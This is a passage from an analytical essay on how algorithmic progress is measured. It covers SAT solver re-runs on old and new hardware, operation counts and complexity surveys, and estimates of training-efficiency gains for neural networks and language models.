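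Counting solved instances avoids inventing a time for unfinished runs, but the counts in the table can't be converted into how many times faster the algorithms became. A solver that already solves 195 of 200 instances also has little room to show improvement.

They also ran programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had written versions of several generations of SAT methods in a uniform style. Because one person wrote them all, differences in their results reflect the methods more than the skill of different programmers. On the 2019 computer, Knuth's version of the older method, without clause learning, solved 4 instances, and his version with clause learning solved 98. On the 1999 computer, they solved 6 and 31. Clause learning therefore appears to have let Knuth's program solve 94 more instances on the 2019 computer and 25 more on the 1999 computer.

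#### Wrong answers

Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, call the time-leap experiment "bogus". They object to the small set of solvers and to the instances, which they consider uncommon, but their most serious objection is that some instances were counted as solved when they had not been. The formula AProVE07-04 is unsatisfiable, but zChaff reported it as satisfiable within 0.1 seconds, without having guessed a single value, and Grasp gave the same wrong answer. Biere and colleagues counted nine such contradictions for the old solvers on the new hardware, excluding instances that only zChaff reported as solved, and seven for the new solvers on an old Sparc computer that Fichte and colleagues had used as a reference.

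Fichte and colleagues had said they did not check the solvers' answers, and according to Biere and colleagues they promised to deal with the problem in an extended version. If all nine contradictions were wrong answers on instances that no other old solver got right, Team HW's combined total would fall from 124 to 115. Software would then be ahead instead of tied, but the general picture would not change. Wrong answers on instances that only zChaff claimed to have solved could lower the total further.

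Three years later, *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) cited the experiment as evidence that "algorithmic progress dominates". The published counts do not support so strong a claim. Removing the wrong answers would bring the counts closer to supporting it, but the result would still depend on the solver and the machine.

### The SAT Museum and the missing breakthrough

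The SAT Museum began as a response to a claim that SAT solving had seen "no major performance breakthrough" in close to two decades. Biere and colleagues attribute the claim to Karem Sakallah, at a Simons Institute seminar in 2023, and to João Marques-Silva, in a 2019 invited talk titled "SAT: Disruption, Demise and Resurgence" (SAT Live, *Pragmatics of SAT invited talk annonced*, 2019). The two created Grasp together.

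To test the claim, Biere and colleagues collected winners of SAT competitions from 1992 to 2022 and added Grasp for its historical importance. They ran every solver on identical 2016 Xeon processors, with limits of 5,000 seconds and 127 GB of memory per instance. The instances came from six competitions between 2002 and 2022.

In May 2024, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, added the 2023 winner and three more sets of instances, one of them with 5,355 formulas from the competition's anniversary track. The SAT Museum's home page still listed nothing newer in February 2026. Here are the numbers of solved instances for some of the solvers:

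| Solver | 2022 instances (400) | 2023 instances (400) | Anniversary instances (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | 14 | 51 | 831 |
| Posit (1995) | 24 | 30 | 865 |
| Grasp (1997) | 7 | 15 | 795 |
| Chaff (2001) | 47 | 87 | 1,715 |
| BerkMin (2003) | 77 | 62 | 2,142 |
| MiniSat (2006) | 147 | 125 | 2,700 |
| Glucose (2011) | 191 | 165 | 3,214 |
| Kissat (2020) | 276 | 220 | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 284 | 223 | 3,953 |
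| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |

Solvers have clearly improved since 2003. The 2021 winner solves 3.7 times as many of the 2022 instances as BerkMin does, and nearly twice as many of the anniversary instances.

It is less clear that this refutes the original claim, which was about breakthroughs. On the instances from 2022, the 2008 version of MiniSat solved 42 more than the best earlier winner, the largest such gain after 2006. Kissat gained 31 in 2020. Biere and colleagues describe most yearly improvements as "rather slow", with a jump every three to five years. They trace one jump to preprocessing, which simplifies a formula before the search starts, and another to a combination of techniques from 2016 onwards. Their conclusion rejects the view that there was no major *progress*, which is easier to refute than the statement they quote at the start, because a doubling in small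 steps is compatible with both major progress and a lack of breakthroughs.

Marques-Silva has his own evidence from MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. A MaxSAT program calls a SAT solver many times on related formulas. With Stepan Kochemazov and Alexey Ignatiev, he compared MiniSat with competition winners from 2016 to 2020 on this task. Biere and colleagues report that the newer solvers were no better than MiniSat, except on two families of instances. They respond with another task that uses repeated calls, finding the variables that have the same value in every solution, on which the newer solver CaDiCaL beats MiniSat by a large margin. Bruno Dutertre, who tested solvers on formulas from program analysis, also found improvements over MiniSat, but his ranking differed from the competition's.

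So newer solvers are much better at solving a single hard formula from a cold start, which is what competitions measure. How much they improve on older solvers in other uses depends on the task. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all have a stake in the competitions, as entrants or organisers.

### Which instances to run

The choice of instances for a re-run can favour solvers from one period. Fichte and colleagues rejected a collection from the early 1990s because Glucose solved nearly every instance in under a second. Many recent competition instances were too large for the 1999 computer. The researchers chose a set drawn from competitions in 2009 and 2012, between the periods of the two teams.

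In the museum's results, the newer solver's advantage depends on the age of the instances. Biere and colleagues report that Chaff solves 32 of the 100 instances from 2002, while the 2022 winner solves 80, or 2.5 times as many. On the 2022 instances, Chaff solves 47 and the winner solves 281, about six times as many. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, since even solving all 100 of the 2002 instances would be only about three times Chaff's total, but newer instances also leave more room for newer solvers to show an advantage.

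Laurent Simon, one of the founders of the modern competitions, suggested that recent methods of selecting instances might be biased towards recent solvers. Biere and colleagues responded with results on the 2011 instances, where the solvers rank in much the same order. BerkMin solves 125 of the 300 instances, the 2008 MiniSat solves 193, and the 2022 winner solves 249. Bias in the recent selection methods therefore doesn't explain the order of the solvers, but it could still affect the size of the gaps between them.

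Bias can also enter within a single year. Teams that enter the competition must submit instances of their own. The 2023 winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, solved 53 more of the 2023 instances than the 2022 winner did, but fewer of the 2022 instances and slightly fewer of the anniversary ones. Biere and colleagues note that teams had arguably submitted instances that suited the new techniques, and ask whether the "bring your own benchmarks" rule causes a large bias. Developers can also tune a solver on the previous year's public instances. Testing on instances that appeared after both solvers removes this advantage, though these may still resemble the newer solver's tuning instances more closely than the older solver's.

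In Marques-Silva's solver table, Grasp is 62 times as fast as Posit on ssa2670-136 and about 15,500 times as fast on bf1355-638. But when both run on the same modern hardware, Posit, which is older and has no clause learning, solves 865 of the museum's anniversary instances and Grasp solves 795. Both results can be correct. Marques-Silva chose formulas that show progress on practical problems, and Grasp takes a long time to choose each guess, especially on large modern formulas. Still, anyone who generalised from bf1355-638 to all SAT solving would have expected Grasp to win easily.

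### Old code on new computers

Old programs rarely run unchanged. Biere and colleagues wrote 9,758 lines of patches, including new build files, and the oldest solvers needed the most work. Some patches only let the code compile with modern compilers, which enforce the language's rules more strictly. Others fixed bugs that changed answers. For example, several solvers had a fixed maximum clause length and silently truncated longer clauses. Shortening "a or b or c" to "a or b" removes one way to satisfy the clause, so the solver could report that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable.

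Critics can reasonably ask whether a patched solver is still the historical one. Boehm1, the winner from 1992, could not read the standard file format or handle more than 1,000 variables until the museum's curators rewrote its input routine. Raising such a limit lets the program attempt formulas its author never intended it for, but leaving it in place would record a failure unrelated to the search method. The curators tried to repair input and compatibility without improving the search. For example, they kept the default size of the stack, a kind of working memory that Boehm1 sometimes exhausted, although a larger one would have reduced the errors. After the repairs, no two solvers gave contradictory answers on any of the six original sets of instances. This is good evidence that the patches introduced no serious faults, but it does not show that the patched solvers run at their original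 speed.

Memory is harder to deal with, because an old solver on a modern computer has resources that its author could not have planned for. On one of the 2022 instances, Grasp used about 84 GB, while the time-leap experiment allowed every solver 512 MB, a realistic amount for a computer around 2002. The limit changes what the experiment measures. A generous one shows what the old method can do today, but for a history of progress it is often more interesting to know what the new method could have done at the time. Only the time-leap design, with its strict limit, addresses that question directly.

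Old solvers may also suffer from settings that suited the formulas of their time, which their developers might have chosen differently for formulas a hundred times as large. Koch and colleagues considered this for optimisation software and used default settings throughout, because new solvers have more settings to adjust and tuning every instance by hand was impractical. Re-running therefore measures the programs as their developers left them, so the measured progress includes years of tuning as well as new ideas.

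### Keeping old solvers alive

Running old and new solvers on one machine requires working copies of the old programs, and many were nearly lost. When Biere and colleagues began collecting in 2019, most old solvers still had web pages, but the links to the code were dead, so some authors searched their old computers for it. The source code of siege seems to be lost, since its author has retired, and only a compiled version remains. Fichte and colleagues found a compiled copy of BerkMin in a backup but could not get it to run on a modern system, though the museum later obtained a working one with help from BerkMin's authors. Old commercial solvers are also hard to run. Koch and colleagues found twenty years "borderline", and their old 32-bit programs failed on one of their newer computers.

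SAT Heritage, which Gilles Audemard, Loïc Paulevé and Laurent Simon presented in 2020, preserves more than a thousand SAT solvers. It keeps the original code and an old compiler in a container, a package that holds a program and the software it depends on, whereas the museum adapts the code to modern compilers. Biere and colleagues object that unpatched solvers would produce too many contradictory answers for a fair comparison, and doubt that containers will keep working for decades without maintenance. They admit that their own patches will need updating too. Fichte and colleagues also advise against relying on containers for long-term experiments, but think a shared system such as SAT Heritage could help if competition organisers adopted it.

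The museum's repaired solvers are better for comparing methods, but the unrepaired program with its old compiler is better for explaining an old recorded time, because it is closer to what somebody ran.

Re-running could also help with Marques-Silva's two tables, since Posit, Grasp and Chaff all survive. He presented the solver table in 2010, and its newest solver is Picosat '08. The museum's curators started from a patched copy of Grasp, dated 2008, that he had given them. Somebody was evidently keeping Grasp working at about the time the table was made, which makes it more likely that the table was itself a re-run on one computer, although the patch could have had another purpose.

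A re-run could test whether Posit also produced the year table's 1994 entries. In the solver table, Posit takes 23 times as long on bf1355-638 as on ssa2670-136, while in the year table the unnamed 1994 solver takes 44 times as long. If the machine factor were the same for both formulas, it would cancel from these ratios, so a researcher could spend perhaps an afternoon running each surviving solver of the period on both formulas to see whose ratio comes closest to 44. A match would be suggestive but not conclusive, because the machine factor varied almost fourfold between instances in Prosser's clique experiments.

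## The case for counting operations instead of seconds

A new computer mainly changes the time a solver takes per operation, not the number of operations it performs. Operation counts therefore let researchers compare programs written decades apart without knowing which computers ran them. Neither of Marques-Silva's tables includes such counts, but someone could re-run Posit on ssa2670-136 and count its guesses. Unless Posit makes random choices, the count should be the same on a 1994 workstation as on a modern laptop.

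The difficulty is deciding what to count. Researchers have used search steps, arithmetic operations, and the rate at which work grows with problem size. Each choice leaves out parts of the computation that a time in seconds would include.

### Search nodes

In the clique experiments described earlier, Prosser counted nodes as well as seconds. A node is one call to the procedure that tries to extend the current clique, so the number of nodes measures how much searching a solver did. MCSa and BBMC visit exactly the same nodes, because they differ only in how they store sets of vertices. Their times on Cyprus, Prosser's reference machine, are quite different:

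| Instance | Nodes visited by each solver | MCSa (seconds) | BBMC (seconds) | MCSa time / BBMC time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-hat1500-1 | 1,184,526 | 14 | 9 | 1.5 |
| brock400-1 | 198,359,829 | 2,888 | 1,421 | 2.0 |
| MANN-a45 | 2,851,572 | 3,766 | 542 | 6.9 |

BBMC was typically twice as fast as the other solver, with a ratio that ranged from 1.5 to 6.9 over 25 standard instances. A history of clique solving measured in nodes would show no progress between the two. That is reasonable if the history is about ways to search less, but it leaves out a speedup that users would notice.

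The amount of work per node varies between instances, even for one solver on one machine. Dividing the times above by the node counts gives about 15 microseconds per node for MCSa on brock400-1 and about 1,300 on MANN-a45.

Node counts can also show progress where a solver has become slower. MCSa limits its search by colouring the graph so that no two joined vertices share a colour. A clique can then contain at most one vertex of each colour, so if the remaining vertices need too few colours to beat the best clique found so far, the solver abandons that part of the search. A variant called MCSb does extra work to reduce the number of colours, so it can abandon parts of the search sooner. On random graphs with 100 to 200 vertices, MCSb visited fewer nodes than MCSa but was always slower, because the extra colouring took more time than it saved. On MANN-a45 it visited 11% fewer nodes and took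 9% longer. Across the standard benchmark graphs, MCSb was faster on 11 and slower on 8.

The same trade-off affects SAT solvers, since clause learning saves guesses but makes each guess cost more.

### Arithmetic operations

Counting individual operations corrects part of this, because a node that takes longer to process contains more of them. But what counts as one operation depends on the processor. BBMC needs two steps on a 32-bit processor for each 64-bit word, so its operation count changes with the machine. Some operations also take longer than others, so a program that performs fewer additions can still take longer if it fetches more numbers from main memory.

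### Growth with problem size

A more abstract approach ignores the processor and most details of the program, and measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the input, $n$. Computer scientists write $O(n^2)$ for an algorithm that needs at most some constant times $n^2$ operations. For example, sorting $n$ file names alphabetically might take $0.5(n^2+n)$ operations. The notation drops the smaller term and the constant 0.5, leaving $n^2$. For 1,000 names, the full formula gives 500,500 operations and the shortened one gives a million.

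Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, used this notation to survey 113 families of algorithms, each containing all the algorithms that solve one problem exactly. They found the families in 57 textbooks and traced their history through more than 1,137 research papers. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced how fast the worst-case running time grows with input size. To measure improvement for a given input size, they divided the first algorithm's operation count by the latest one's and converted the ratio to an average yearly rate. They compared these rates with the growth in processor speed on SPECInt, a standard benchmark, from 1978 to 2017.

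The answer depends heavily on the input size. If an old algorithm needs $n$ operations and a new one needs $\log_2 n$, the improvement is

$$\frac{n}{\log_2 n}$$

which is about 15 for an input of 100 and nearly 4 million for an input of 100 million. Sherry and Thompson report this range for nearest-neighbour search, the problem of finding the stored item most similar to a given one. Over the 110 families for which they could calculate a rate, they found:

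| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The algorithms and dates are the same in every row. Just under half the families barely improved, even on large inputs. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% per year because a later algorithm avoided the exponential growth of the first.

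A survey this broad addresses the selection problem in Marques-Silva's tables well. Sherry and Thompson say that estimates from a few case studies are unlikely to represent the whole field. But their sample depends on what textbook authors considered important, which may favour problems with an instructive series of improvements.

#### Dropped constants and worst cases

An algorithm whose work grows more slowly with input size can still take longer in practice if its constant factor is large enough. The best-known example is the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 for multiplying matrices. Its constant factor and those of its successors are so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no implementation of any of them.

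To check whether constant factors change the measured improvement, Sherry and Thompson counted steps with the constants included, usually from the pseudocode in the original paper. For example, pseudocode with four successive loops that each run $n$ times has $4n$ steps. They could do this for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and the improvements were nearly the same with and without constants. This is strong evidence for those families, but Sherry and Thompson are more cautious about the rest, because complicated algorithms are harder to count and more likely to have large constants.

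For SAT solving, measuring only the worst case is a bigger problem than ignoring constant factors. Clause learning made solvers enormously faster on many industrial formulas, but they still take exponential time on some formulas. A measure of worst-case growth would therefore miss most of the progress described in the earlier sections. It would also miss the gains from tuning and better programming, which accounted for much of the progress in optimisation software.

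Sherry and Thompson found an average of only 1.44 improvements per algorithm family after the first algorithm, so by their measure algorithms advance in rare, large jumps. But the measure cannot detect small gains that might have come between those jumps, so progress may have been smoother than it looks.

#### Approximate answers

Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, extended the survey to algorithms that may return a slightly wrong answer. They found that approximation had substantially reduced the growth of running time for about a fifth of the 118 problems they examined. The share of problems with an algorithm whose work grows only in proportion to the input rose from 35% to 43%.

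Accepting an approximate solution to the travelling-salesman problem can save a lot of computing time. Solving one instance with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time. Li and colleagues say that an approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes, with work that grows as $n^3$ and a tour at most 1.5 times the shortest length.

This example also shows that worst-case growth is a poor predictor of running time in seconds. For 100,000 stops, $n^3$ is $10^{15}$, which would take a processor performing a billion operations per second more than eleven days. If the method finishes in minutes on an ordinary computer, it must need far fewer than $n^3$ operations.

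Li and colleagues ignored constant factors, citing Sherry and Thompson's finding that they usually matter little. But that finding came from exact algorithms, and Li and colleagues mention large constants in the fastest approximate methods for one version of the travelling-salesman problem. Their speed-up estimates for approximate algorithms are therefore less certain than those for exact algorithms. These estimates also need a stated error tolerance, since an algorithm can be millions of times faster than the best exact method if a 50% error is acceptable and no faster if it is not.

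### Training a network to a fixed accuracy

Counting operations became the usual method for neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a network means adjusting its parameters on examples to improve its answers. Most of this work is multiplying and adding numbers in large tables, so a count of arithmetic operations describes training better than it would describe a SAT solver's search. Researchers call the total number of operations the training compute.

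Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, set the pattern. They started from AlexNet, a 2012 network that classified photographs in a collection called ImageNet. Their copy of AlexNet included the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images. They then trained later networks, mostly from publicly available code, and calculated how much compute each had used when it reached the same accuracy:

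$$\text{training compute} = \text{operations per image} \times \text{images per pass} \times \text{passes}$$

By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet for the same task. The required compute had halved about every 16 months, while Moore's law would have improved hardware efficiency 11-fold over the same seven years. Like Bixby's tests of CPLEX versions, this comparison runs old and new methods on a fixed task, but its result does not depend on which processor the researchers used.

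The formula also shows where the gain came from. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the images than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. GoogleNet, which came before EfficientNet-b0, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but more than twice as many operations per pass, for a 4.3-fold reduction in total operations.

#### How firm the 44-fold gain is

AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and the last 28 added 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped at 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold efficiency gain instead of a 44-fold one.

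The later networks were sensitive to training settings too. With the suggested settings, many of them reached AlexNet's accuracy on pass 31, when the program cut the size of its adjustments to a tenth. Hernandez and Brown made this reduction gradual for every network except AlexNet, which often increased the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing the networks' final accuracy. So even an exact operation count for a training run depends on how well somebody tuned the run.

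The measured contribution of algorithms also depends on the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that algorithms look less important when the target is easier, because an early network can reach it with a little more compute. If the target is hard, an early network might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it, so almost all the improvement seems to come from algorithms. The 44-fold figure measures progress towards AlexNet's accuracy specifically.

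Hernandez and Brown also compared operations with money. For a higher target, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 network, they found a tenfold reduction in operations. In a public competition with the same target, the cost of training fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The larger factor also reflects cheaper hardware and cloud services, and programs that keep the processors busier. Halving the processors' idle time is useful, but a count of operations does not include that improvement, just as a count of nodes does not include the gain from BBMC's faster sets.

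### Inferring efficiency from published models

Large language models, which learn to predict text, are too expensive for most researchers to retrain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) therefore inferred algorithmic progress from published results. They collected more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 that had been tested on three standard collections of text. About 231 of these models had all the information the analysis needed: a publication date, a test result, the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

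Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error $L$ to its number of parameters $P$ and its amount of training text $D$. They assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra text, and that both bonuses grow exponentially with the year $Y$:

$$L = \frac{A}{\left(P\,e^{a(Y-Y_0)}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D\,e^{b(Y-Y_0)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

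Here $Y_0$ is a reference year, and the researchers estimated the other constants from the data. Suppose a 2020 model predicts text as well as a 2018 model that has twice as many parameters and was trained on the same amount of text. In the fit, the difference in parameters would count as two years of algorithmic progress.

Training compute is roughly $6PD$, so the two bonuses multiply, and effective compute (the compute that older methods would have needed for the same result) doubles every

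$$\frac{\ln 2}{a+b} \text{ years}$$

The preferred version of the formula gave a median doubling time of 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold per year, which later writers usually round to 3. The 95% confidence interval was about 5 to 14 months, or roughly 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold per year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews such estimates, gives a much wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold after recalculation with updated data.

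The form of the equation also adds uncertainty. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result. Versions in which the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed or changed over time predicted almost as well as the preferred one, but they describe a different kind of progress, in which gains vary with the size of the model.

The equation also assumes that all developers are equally good in a given year. Parker Whitfill objected to this, and Epoch AI calls his criticism potentially "devastating" because true growth might be up to nine times slower than such a fit implies.

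### Estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold per year

Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, mentioned earlier for its common capability scale, gives about 6-fold per year, with a range of 2 to 50 depending on the models used. It first estimates how capability rises with training compute, using only 12 models from three generations of Llama, and then attributes any remaining improvement in other models to algorithms. A more direct method in the same paper, which tracks the least compute needed for a given capability, gives a central estimate of about 10-fold, with individual results from 2-fold to 400-fold.

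MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures something narrower, namely how fast the training compute needed to match an already achieved level of capability falls. It groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level, it fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold.

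| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to predict text equally well, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.8 to 5.3 originally, 1.5 to 64 with updated data |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Compute for equal capability on a scale built from many benchmarks | about 6 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Least compute to match a benchmark score that another model has already reached, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |

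The three rows do not contradict each other, since catching up should be easier than advancing. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI cites the early example DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute. The usual count of training compute leaves out what was used to train the teacher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to exclude distilled models from its main estimate, while MIRI includes them because a developer who wants to catch up can use any existing model.

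Developers can also train models specifically for the benchmarks in an index, which makes later models look more capable than they are on other tasks. MIRI's figures generally cover only pre-training, the initial stage of learning from text, and leave out the compute a model uses to answer. Recent "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering, so they partly replace training compute with compute at the time of use. Counting search nodes has the same problem, because a method can reduce the operations that researchers count by adding others that they don't.

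A 2026 reply, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three estimates with similar halving times. Ho and colleagues' figure for pre-training is 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold per year, which is a halving time of 6 months. The third estimate, 7½ months, comes from the falling price of running models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. A model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train, so the agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it looks.

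#### When the compute is itself an estimate

Developers often do not publish how much compute they used. If they publish the number of parameters $P$ and the amount of training text $D$, $6PD$ gives a reasonable estimate. Otherwise analysts have to infer the compute from other clues, because the number of operations is unknown, just as the hardware is unknown for some benchmark times.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* shows how much errors in compute estimates can matter. An early version of the analysis gave rates such as 200-fold per year, partly because a database listed far too little compute for two models. The method uses the model with the least compute at each capability level, so an estimate that is too low can set the trend, while one that is too high usually has no effect. The median rate is 13-fold per year with only the most reliable compute estimates,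 16-fold when those rated "likely" are added, and 70-fold with all the estimates. The weighted average changes much less across the same three sets, from 47-fold to 57-fold to 55-fold.

The fitted line for each level also depends on which model reached that level first. At one level, Grok-3 was first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. The gap arose because one developer had used far more compute than necessary, not because algorithms improved tenfold in a week. The fitted line for that level falls about 30,000-fold per year, while the line for the next level falls about 2-fold.

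A commenter suggested that two very large models, Grok-3 and Llama 3.1-405B, accounted for the whole result. The post's author removed both and got a weighted average of 44-fold and an unchanged median of 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The finding of progress well above 3-fold therefore does not depend on those two models, but the results are too scattered to support an exact rate.

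### Gains that depend on scale

Counting operations removes the effect of the processor, but the gap between two methods can still depend on how many operations each one gets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at $10^{15}$ operations, and 26 times less at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Extending the trend to $10^{23}$ operations, about the scale of the largest models in the paper's data for 2024 and 2025, gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold.

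If developers adopt the transformer once and then only increase their training compute, its measured advantage over the LSTM will keep growing. In a fit like Ho and colleagues', that growth will appear as a steady annual rate of algorithmic progress, even though nobody has invented anything since. On this account, most of the gain over the LSTM comes from the transformer itself and a better balance between parameters and training text.

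A more careful version of the calculation gives a gain of about 2.2-fold per year at $10^{23}$ operations. Its weak point is extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at about $10^{18}$ operations, and below $10^{17}$ for the LSTM. The result therefore depends on the trend continuing for at least five more powers of ten. The paper also took its figure for the effect of better data from earlier work instead of measuring it.

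Better data may explain much of the rest. Progress of 10-fold per year would mean a millionfold gain in the six years between the models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI notes that their designs are too similar to plausibly account for that. Over the same period, developers moved from lightly filtered web pages to carefully selected and often artificially generated text. Whether better data counts as algorithmic progress depends on the definition, as it did with compilers. Epoch AI prefers the term software progress, and its best guess for the rate is about 10-fold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

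### One model, two scores

All these estimates assume that a benchmark score depends only on the model, but it can also depend on how people run it. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when it reasons at length before answering and 41 when it does not.

Dividing one of these scores by the other does not give a speed-up, because they don't measure time. But an analyst using them to estimate training efficiency would have two levels of capability to match with a single amount of training compute.

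## Which algorithm stands for a year

Running solvers on one known computer removes the uncertainty about hardware, but "the best time of 2003" still depends on which solver represents that year. Marques-Silva's solver table has two candidates, Chaff and Minisat, and they give different rates of progress.

### Three definitions of a year's best

A historian can choose one well-known program, such as Grasp or Chaff, to represent its year, or, more formally, the overall winner of a competition. A third option is to take the year's best time on each instance, so that several programs represent the year together. Competition organisers call this imaginary combination the virtual best solver. SAT Competition's *SAT 2009 Competition* (2009) describes it as a solver with a perfect oracle that instantly identifies the most efficient entrant for each instance, or as one that runs all the entrants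 in parallel.

These definitions can disagree even about whether solvers improved. Here are times in seconds for three instances from Marques-Silva's solver table, where Picosat is the only solver for 2008:

| Instance | Chaff '03 | Minisat '03 | Faster of the two | Picosat '08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4pipe_4_ooo | 17.47 | 110.97 | 17.47 | 44.95 |
| fifo8_300 | 348.5 | 53.66 | 53.66 | 39.31 |
| w08_15 | >1800 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 71.89 |
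| Average speed-up to Picosat | at least 4.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 | |

The last row is the geometric mean of the three speed-ups, calculated from the listed times on the assumption that all the solvers ran on one computer. Chaff is a natural choice for a named solver because nearly every later solver adopted its techniques. If Chaff represents 2003, solvers became at least 4.4 times as fast by 2008. Minisat would win a contest on these instances because Chaff fails to finish one of them. If Minisat represents 2003 instead, the speed-up is only 1.7. If we compare best-of-year times, solvers seem to have become about 10% slower.

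That apparent decline is partly an artefact, because the best-of-year times for 2003 come from two solvers and those for 2008 from one. Adding another solver from 2008 could only have shortened the later times. A fair comparison uses the same definition for both years and a similar number of solvers in each. The old tables don't show how many solvers anyone tried.

### Picking a winner

Even a competition winner, chosen by a published rule, is a partly arbitrary choice, because a different rule can produce a different winner. In 2005 and 2007, the SAT competition used a "purse" system, which rewarded speed and gave extra credit to solvers that succeeded where others failed. SAT Competition (2009) re-scored the 2007 results under several rules and asked the 2009 entrants to vote on the rules. In one of the three sets of results, Minisat solved the most instances, 71, but TTS had the highest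 purse score after solving 37. In another, the solver with the highest purse score solved 203 instances, while a different solver solved the most, 231.

The organisers traced the disagreement to two meanings of "best". Users want the solver most likely to solve their own instances, while the research community may want to reward an innovative solver that handles instances the others cannot. The organisers also reported a complaint that, under the purse system, one solver's results could change the ranking of two others. *The SAT 2009 competition results* (Le Berre, Roussel and colleagues, 2009) reports that the most popular proposal, with nine votes, was to rank solvers by the number of instances solved and break ties by total time. By 2023 the rule had changed again, to PAR-2, a score that counts each unfinished run as twice the time limit. Balyo, Heule and colleagues (2023) used it because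 it rewards speed as well as the number of instances solved.

Old winning solvers may also be unavailable. *Winners of the SAT Competition from 2002*, a page from Johannes Kepler University Linz, explains how researchers there chose a solver for each year in their charts of progress. They left out parallel solvers and portfolios, which combine several existing solvers. For most years this left an obvious winner. In 2019, CaDiCaL solved more instances than the official winner but had a lower score, and they kept the official winner. Forklift came first in 2003 and 2004, but they could not obtain a copy. For 2003 they substituted BerkMin, which had solved one more instance than siege.

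That one instance can noticeably change the measured progress since 2003. In re-runs by Biere and colleagues, BerkMin solved 77 of the 400 instances from the 2022 competition and siege solved 56. On the 2023 instances, BerkMin solved 62 and siege solved 81. Progress since 2003 would therefore look larger on the 2022 instances, and smaller on the 2023 instances, if siege rather than BerkMin were the starting point.

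### Two years of progress and a change of definition

The 2009 competition allows a direct comparison between the effect of the definition and the effect of progress, because Le Berre and colleagues also ran leading solvers from 2007 on the 2009 instances. The table gives the number of instances solved in the final round:

| Category | Best solver from 2007 | Winner in 2009 | Virtual best solver in 2009 |
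|---|---|---|---|
| Application (292 instances) | 180 (Rsat) | 204 (Precosat) | 229 |
| Crafted (300 instances) | 150 (Minisat) | 156 (Clasp) | 187 |

The best single solver of 2009 finished 24 more application instances than the best of 2007, and the virtual best solver of 2009 finished another 25. On crafted instances, two years of progress added 6, and switching to the virtual best solver added 31. Comparing a named solver from 2007 with the virtual best solver of 2009 would therefore measure that switch at least as much as the progress.

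Even the comparison between single solvers probably favours the newer ones, because of how the organisers chose the instances. They first ran three recent prize-winners, Rsat, Minisat and Picosat, on the application instances and classed an instance as hard if none of the three finished it. They aimed for half of the final selection to be hard, so they included many instances because leading older solvers had failed on them, but none because the newer Precosat had. Rsat still solved at least 32 of the 144 hard instances in the final, presumably because the time limit was longer.

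### Arguments over the virtual best solver

In their study of optimisation software, Koch and colleagues give a practical reason for comparing virtual best solvers. They ask, if someone needs to solve a particular instance, "why not use the best solver available?" In tests for an earlier collection of problems, MIPLIB 2010, the three main commercial solvers had roughly the same average time, but on single instances the slowest could take 1,000 times as long as the fastest, and which solver was fastest depended largely on the instance. When the collection came out, at least one of the three could solve each instance within an hour, but no single solver could do so for all of them until years later.

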